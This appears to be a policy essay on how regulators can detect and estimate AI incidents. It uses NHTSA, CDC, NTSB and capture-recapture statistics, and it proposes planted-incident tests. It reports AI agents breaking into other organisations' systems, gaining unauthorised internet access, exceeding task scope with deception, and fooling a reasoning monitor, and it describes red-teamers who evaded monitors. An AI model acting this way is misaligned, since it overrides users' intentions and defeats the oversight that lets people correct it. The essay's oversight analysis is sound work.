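Poor staffing contributed to NHTSA's failures. In 2014 one employee did the first screening of all consumer complaints, about 330 a day, and spent only half the day on it. Half of an eight-hour day allows about 44 seconds per complaint. The screener set aside roughly 90% of them and passed the rest to eight colleagues. Three of the staff assigned to airbags had no training in them, including one originally hired to review child seats.

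An AI office could hire enough staff to do better. Screening 10,000 reports a year, at 20 minutes each, would take about two full-time employees. If one report in ten needed a day of follow-up, the office would need four more. Conducting 20 full investigations a year, each taking three people two months, would require another ten. Screening therefore takes few staff, but an office that can only screen will accumulate serious cases it cannot investigate.

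More recent audits of NHTSA suggest that reorganisation alone does not solve this problem. In 2023 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the agency had restructured its defects office and modernised its data systems but still missed its time targets for all five types of investigation examined. The Independent reported that 33 of the 35 investigations in the auditors' sample were late.

Staff also need rules for deciding what is urgent. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose criteria for sorting AI incidents into those that need international coordination, those that call for an alert, and those that need no international response. An incident belongs in the first group, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, model weights are stolen, or a developer loses control of a model.

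Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten documented incidents. Five qualified for coordination and two for an alert. One of the remaining three was an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user, who later carried out a school shooting. This case did not qualify because AI had not caused the shooting. Excluding it may be reasonable for international coordination, but a national regulator would want to know why the warning went no further. A regulator should therefore also ask what it could learn from an incident, whatever the cause.

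### Finding a pattern with a ratio

After triage, staff can search for patterns with the proportional reporting ratio, a measure from drug safety. The ratio is the share of one product's reports that mention a certain problem, divided by the share for all other products. For example, an office with reports about several AI models could use it to compare how often one model's reports describe an agent deleting files without permission with how often the other models' reports do.

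| | Reports of deleted files | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| All other models | 30 | 3,000 | 1% |

The ratio is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. If Model A resembled the others, about four of its 400 reports would mention deleted files. Chance would rarely produce 20, so the office should investigate. It should be more careful if it has checked many combinations of model and failure, because ten models and 100 kinds of failure produce 1,000 ratios, and some will be high by chance, especially those based on two or three reports.

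The ratio compares reports with other reports, not with how much people use each model, so it does not measure risk. If customers gave Model A 40 million tasks and the other models 60 million, both groups would have one report of deleted files for every two million tasks. Model A's ratio would be high only because its users report other problems less often.

The ratio can also fall without the agent becoming any safer. If users sent another 3,600 complaints about Model A's tone, reports of deleted files would fall to 0.5% of its total and the ratio to 0.5. Publicity can distort the figures too. Reports of bowel obstruction after RotaShield rose from 15 in early July 1999 to 112 by the end of the year, probably because CDC's warning prompted doctors to report earlier cases.

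A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the 20 reports, remove duplicates, ask the developer how much people use the model and try to reproduce the fault. Duplicates can still be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the federal database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources.

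### What makes reports comparable?

To calculate the ratio, an office has to know which model each report is about, and reporters have to describe similar failures in similar terms. California's list of what a report must contain does not include the model's name.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has proposed an international format for AI incident reports. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) drew up 88 possible questions from four existing classification systems and databases, and kept 29. The seven mandatory questions cover the incident's title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, and the type and severity of harm. In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues published a more detailed template.

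| Information | California | OECD framework | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Not listed | Optional | Required |
| Dates | Date of incident | Optional | Start, detection and end, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| Type of harm | Only as a reason why the incident qualifies | Required, from a list | Required, from a list |
| Possible cause | Not listed | How the AI system was involved | Suspected technical and human factors |
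| Link to earlier reports | Developer may amend its report | None | Incident number on follow-up reports |
| Amount of use | Not listed | Optional, in broad bands | Not listed |

An office that received only answers to the OECD framework's mandatory questions might not know which model had failed. A short mandatory list makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a member of the public may not know a model's version. But the framework lets authorities make more questions mandatory. A regulator of frontier AI should require the model's name and version, because most of its reports will come from developers, who know both.

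The known, estimated and unknown labels let a developer report early without pretending to be certain. Clear definitions matter just as much. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the European Commission's draft form could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template uses the day the system returned to normal, but that does not settle when an incident begins. An honest report on OpenAI's agents could start with their first unauthorised internet access in May or with the July attack, so the same events could appear to last eight weeks or five days.

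Manufacturers can code similar problems differently even when the categories are fixed. NHTSA gave them 24 codes for a vehicle's components and conditions, and part of an airbag inside a seat could fall under airbags, seats or the electrical system. When manufacturers asked which code to use, NHTSA's analysts declined to advise them. An AI office could avoid this by answering such questions, publishing examples and having its own staff recode a sample of reports.

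None of the three formats requires a figure for how much people use the model. The office could collect these figures separately every quarter, so reporters wouldn't have to look them up during an emergency.

### Harms that never become an incident

Some harms build up through many small events. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that users of xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Someone filling in a form designed for single incidents could record each image as a minor case. European financial rules address a similar problem by requiring firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues find no equivalent rule in SB 53.

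Other harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call them standing conditions, and give the psychological effects of chatbots as an example. According to OpenAI's figures, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, though ChatGPT did not necessarily cause them. A rule that required a report whenever such signs appeared would apply every week, but one that required a report only after a distinct incident might never apply.

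Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, modeled on how banks track fraud losses. The developer measures how often a harm occurs and reports when the rate moves outside an agreed range. Developers and regulators would first agree on common categories of harm, which developers would then measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Someone would then decide which changes trigger a report, such as a sudden rise or a sustained increase over several months.

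Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, and the share showing signs of a mental health crisis rises from 0.07% to 0.08% after an update. That is 70,000 more people a week, but no single conversation would reveal the change. If the agreed limit were 0.075%, the developer would have to report the rise and investigate whether the update had caused it.

The common categories do not exist yet. Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a conversation undermines a user's own judgement, but this measure only partly overlaps with OpenAI's categories. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that reliable baselines will require sustained data collection, probably across several developers.

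If a developer reset the baseline every quarter, a harm that grew by 3% each time might never cross the limit, but it would be 43% more common after three years. A fixed baseline prevents this but still treats the starting level as normal, so regulators could add an absolute ceiling for the most serious harms. When a developer changes the software that detects a harm, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Otherwise, the regulator could mistake a change in measurement for a change in behaviour.

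### Should AI have its own investigation board?

A regulator that investigates a serious incident may have to examine its own mistakes. In the GM case, the inspector general and a congressional committee exposed many of NHTSA's failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) avoids much of this conflict of interest because it does not regulate the companies it investigates.

Wei and Heim attribute the NTSB's collaborative approach partly to its insulation from politics and its willingness to let outside experts and affected parties take part. Companies have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the incident. After the July break-in, a similar board for AI could have compared OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's from the start.

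The board would need a legal right to those records and to a preserved copy of the model, which METR and Redwood did not have. It could ask the companies' engineers to explain how their systems worked, but its own staff should write the conclusions. Otherwise, a company with more experts than the board could steer the findings.

A small permanent staff would have been busy in the summer of 2026, when four large developers disclosed break-ins by their models. Serious AI incidents may be too rare to occupy the staff all the time, but it could study near misses in quieter periods. A board without regulatory power cannot enforce its recommendations, but legislators could at least require the regulator to answer each one publicly.

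A board would do less to prevent a failure like the GM case, because somebody first has to notice that scattered complaints describe one problem. The office that receives the reports would still need its own analysts.

### Who learns what happened?

When CDC recommended postponing RotaShield, it told parents and doctors which symptoms to look for, because early treatment could avoid surgery. It also published a table of all 15 cases with each infant's state, age, sex, number of doses and days from dose to illness, but no names. The people who had sent the reports could see how CDC had used them, and other doctors could recognise a similar case.

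An AI office could give every reporter, even an anonymous one, a reference number for checking the outcome. In its reply, the office could say whether it had seen similar cases, what it had decided and what the reporter should watch for. A reply also lets the reporter correct a misunderstanding before the office closes the case.

California's law provides for much less. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports, developers' assessments of internal use and reports from covered employees are all exempt from public records law.

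Developers and researchers may therefore learn how many incidents occurred, but not enough about any of them to check their own systems. The federal government could learn more, because Cal OES may send it full reports. The law does not list other states or foreign governments as recipients, so New York might have to rely on the same summary as everyone else.

Cal OES could keep the reports secret and still publish the practical lesson. After Anthropic's incidents, for example, it could have used a one-page notice to tell every developer to check whether supposedly isolated test machines could reach the internet. The notice would not have needed to name Anthropic or describe its models. Cal OES could issue such notices within days of confirming a problem, or wait until the problem is fixed if the details would help an attacker.

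The first yearly report may contain very little, because it covers only critical safety incidents and Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. A legislator who saw a total of zero might conclude that there had been few serious incidents in 2026. Cal OES could reduce that risk by also publishing how many reports it received, how many it judged to fall below the threshold and why.

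## How can an oversight body estimate what it is not being told?

A yearly total of zero can mean that nothing reportable happened or that the reports never arrived. Google and Meta had disclosed no break-ins by their models in July 2026, but both had confirmed one by the end of September. Officials can't see unreported events, but they can work out how unlikely a total of zero would be if every reportable event were reported.

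### How surprising is a year without reports?

Suppose officials expect three reportable events a year. If events occur independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of a year without reports as e^(−λr), where λ is the expected number of events, r is the share that developers report, and e is about 2.718. If developers report everything, the probability is e^(−3), or about 5%. If they report one event in ten, officials should expect 0.3 reports, and the probability of receiving none is e^(−0.3), or about 74%. A year without reports is therefore about 15 times as likely when developers report one event in ten as when they report everything.

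Officials still have to combine this ratio with what they believed beforehand. A silent year should raise their estimate of the chance that the channel is broken from 50% to 94%, or from 10% to 62%.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumed three events.

| Expected events a year | Chance of no reports if developers report all | Chance of no reports if they report one in ten | How far silence favours the broken channel |
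|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 74% | 15 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 45% | About 1,300 to 1 |

California's SB 53 probably belongs near the top of the table, because most of its incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. A count of zero reports could not have settled the question, because companies that were complying would probably also have had nothing to report.

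A duty to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems would set a low threshold for reporting. In 2026 the public learned of at least eight such incidents: four at Anthropic, two at OpenAI, and at least one each at Meta and Google. A wider reporting duty therefore produces more reports and also makes the absence of reports more informative.

When an industry reports no incidents, the Poisson formula can overstate the evidence of underreporting if incidents share a cause. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. If the three expected events usually happened together, in one cluster a year on average, there would be a 37% chance of a year without any, even if developers reported everything.

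Officials could estimate how many incidents to expect by multiplying an incident rate by the amount of use. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, so a rival that had run 70,500 similar tests might expect three. But Anthropic's rate reflects a configuration error at one partner, and the rate could be much higher or lower for a rival with different test machines.

Government tests provide another rate. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so officials could not apply the 8% rate to ordinary use.

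### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Officials with two incomplete lists of incidents can estimate how many incidents are on neither list. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A researcher marks the animals in one catch, releases them and checks what share of a later catch is marked. The Danish scientist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used the method in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

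Suppose developers report 40 incidents, outsiders find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers reported 12 of the 30 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports are 40% of a total of 100 (40 × 30 / 12). The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 42 on neither list. Because only 12 incidents overlap, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 63 to 137 for the total.

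The two lists should cover roughly the same population and period, a condition set out in *Estimating the Total Number of Residential Fire-Related Incidents*, a study of unreported house fires in Australia. Staff must also recognise when two reports describe the same incident. If they missed four of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150.

The hardest condition to meet is independence, which means that an incident's presence on one list must not make it more or less likely to be on the other. Conspicuous incidents are more likely to be on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. In the table, developers report 80% of conspicuous incidents and 20% of the rest.

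| | True number | Developers report | Outsiders find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Inconspicuous | 120 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The totals on the lists are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100, but the true number is 140, and 82 incidents are unseen instead of 42. Applying the formula separately to each row gives the right answers, 20 and 120. Officials can do this only if they know what makes an incident conspicuous. They will also miss any kind of incident that one of the sources could never detect, such as an agent's misbehaviour on a developer's internal network.

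The estimate can also be too high. This would happen if developers stopped reporting incidents that newspapers had already covered, because fewer incidents would then appear in both sources.

Researchers have checked the method against records of workplace deaths in Norway, where employers must notify the Labour Inspection Authority when an accident at work kills an employee. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) covers deaths in land-based industries from 2000 to 2003. The authority had registered 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 246 deaths, 32 more than the two lists contained together. Two registers of compensation claims held 32 deaths that were on neither list.

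The exact match was partly luck. Pairing the authority's list with one of the compensation registers gave an estimate of 265, and some deaths may have been missing from all four sources. Even so, the register that employers were legally required to report to held at most 70% of the deaths. A death at work also leaves a body and a death certificate, and Norway's national identity numbers make it easy to match names across lists, but AI incidents have no equivalent of these.

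The method can also show which groups' reports are missing. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compares two lists of injuries, one with 70,063 and the other with 44,075. Both lists included 31,189 of the same injuries. After adjusting for sex, age and country of birth, the researchers estimated that 13,522 more were on neither list. Under-reporting was 50% higher among workers in precarious jobs than among those in standard ones. An AI regulator could look for a similar gap between developers' permanent staff and the contractors who test their models.

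### What the AI data can support

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR began collecting them for an assessment of internal AI agents in February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded the scope of its task and used some deception. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

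The 44 cases are a selection, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, so the list partly reflects how much each company publishes. METR acknowledges it cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

According to Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026), Tommy Shaffer Shane and two colleagues searched posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 separate incidents of AI agents misbehaving. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319, perhaps because agents misbehaved more often or because more people used them and posted about it.

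Putting METR's 44 and these 698 into the capture-recapture formula would produce a meaningless number. METR drew on its own tests and developers' documents, while people on X mostly describe AI systems they use themselves. Nobody has published a comparison showing which cases appear on both lists.

Other sources are not independent of the developers. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has entries on Anthropic's July incidents, but their details come from the company's own disclosure, so the entries do not show that outsiders would have found the incidents. Victims would be a more independent source, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations the company had reached had not noticed the intrusions. If no incident is reported by both victims and developers, the formula divides by zero and gives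 no estimate.

California has not published a count of reports under SB 53, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. According to ObjectSecurity, the Attorney General must also start publishing summaries of whistleblower reports that year. Outsiders will not be able to match the two sets of anonymous totals, but officials could compare the underlying reports if the two offices that hold them were allowed to share them. There is currently too little data for even a rough estimate of how many AI incidents go unreported.

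There is better evidence that automated monitoring misses faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The AI services also had more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools designed for other kinds of service.

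These incidents were mostly slow performance and failed deployments, so 38.3% is not an estimate for safety incidents such as agents breaking into companies. It also excludes faults that neither people nor monitors noticed. Estimating how many went unnoticed would require knowing how many incidents were found by both a person and a monitor, but Chen and colleagues count each incident as found by one or the other. Developers could provide this information by recording every person and monitor that detected an incident, instead of only the first to raise the alarm.

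### Testing the channel directly

An oversight body can avoid some of these problems by planting a known number of incidents. Suppose an outside team plants 20 realistic incidents in developers' logs over a year, and the developers report 12 of them. The reporting rate is 60%, with a 95% range of about 36% to 81%. If the developers also reported 30 genuine incidents, the best estimate of the true number is 50 (30 / 0.6), with a range of 37 to 83 from uncertainty about the reporting rate alone. This assumes that developers are as likely to report genuine incidents as planted ones. To prevent false alarms, an independent custodian would keep a list of the planted incidents and reveal that an incident was planted before anyone shut down a model or called the police over it.

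Evaluators have already run similar tests of monitoring software. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled existing monitors. It also reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Both exercises tested whether monitors could detect misbehaviour, not whether an engineer who saw an alert would have told a regulator.

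A timed drill can test those later steps. Officials give a developer's duty team logs showing that an agent has entered another company's systems. They then record when someone recognises the event as reportable, when a lawyer approves the report and when the office has enough information to act. A developer that took 12 days would meet California's 15-day deadline but miss New York's 72-hour one. Because the team knows it is a drill, the result shows how fast the developer can report but not whether it would choose to report a real incident.

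Anonymous staff surveys can provide evidence of whether reportable events are being reported. It is better to ask employees whether the most recent event they thought reportable was reported, with "I don't know" as a separate answer, than to ask how many incidents they saw. Ten people may have seen the same outage, which would inflate the total. Employees who fear being identified may not reply, so an outsider should collect the answers and publish results only for large groups. A very low response rate from one safety team would justify a visit by the oversight body.

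The easiest test is to take publicly known incidents and check whether, when and how the office learned of each one. A missing report does not prove that a company broke the law. For example, Cal OES decided that OpenAI's break-in fell below the reporting threshold. Officials should therefore record separately whether the law required a report and whether anyone made one. The results will usually make the channel look more reliable than it is, because incidents that become public tend to be conspicuous.

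Developers can use known incidents to test their own searches. Anthropic's July review missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company discovered the gap in August while assembling material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts. This search found all four incidents and no others as severe. The result is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so the search may be worse at finding unfamiliar incidents.

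Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but the monitors missed the incident that worried the company most. They had classified the environment as simulated because of Claude Mythos 5's reasoning. A search could miss an unfamiliar incident in the same way.

### Who should run the tests, and what should they reward?

A developer that tested its own reporting channel could warn its staff beforehand, and the office that receives the reports might not want to publish poor results. A state auditor or the legislature's audit office could instead commission technical evaluators to run the tests inside the companies, for the same reason that a separate body should recheck auditors' work.

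METR's agreement to investigate the four incidents at Anthropic suggests what access a statutory tester would need. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. A statutory tester would also need a right of entry, since METR could investigate only with Anthropic's consent.

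The testers should examine the oversight body too. They could send a few planted reports through the Cal OES portal, posing as members of the public, to find out whether anyone reads them and how long a reply takes.

Ranking developers by the number of incidents they report would reward those that report less. On METR's list, Anthropic would look worst largely because it publishes so much detail. Planted cases allow a fairer comparison. Suppose Developer A reports 40 genuine incidents and 18 of 20 planted ones, while Developer B reports two genuine incidents and one of 20 planted ones. Dividing each developer's genuine reports by the share of planted cases it reported gives an estimated 44 incidents at A and 40 at B. The estimate for B is extremely uncertain, because reporting one planted case in 20 is compatible with a true total anywhere from eight to more than a thousand. That uncertainty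 is a good reason to inspect B first.

A regulator could score developers on the share of planted and publicly known incidents they report, and how quickly, but not on the number of genuine incidents they have. Developers might respond by reporting every trivial alert, so the score should also account for false alarms. Testers would need to vary the planted cases, because staff would otherwise learn to recognise them.

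Developers that report no incidents should have to explain how they looked for them. A useful statement would give the number of transcripts searched, the search method, and how many known or planted incidents the search found. Anthropic's account of its second search contains most of this. If a developer answered only "none", officials could ask for these details before recording a zero.
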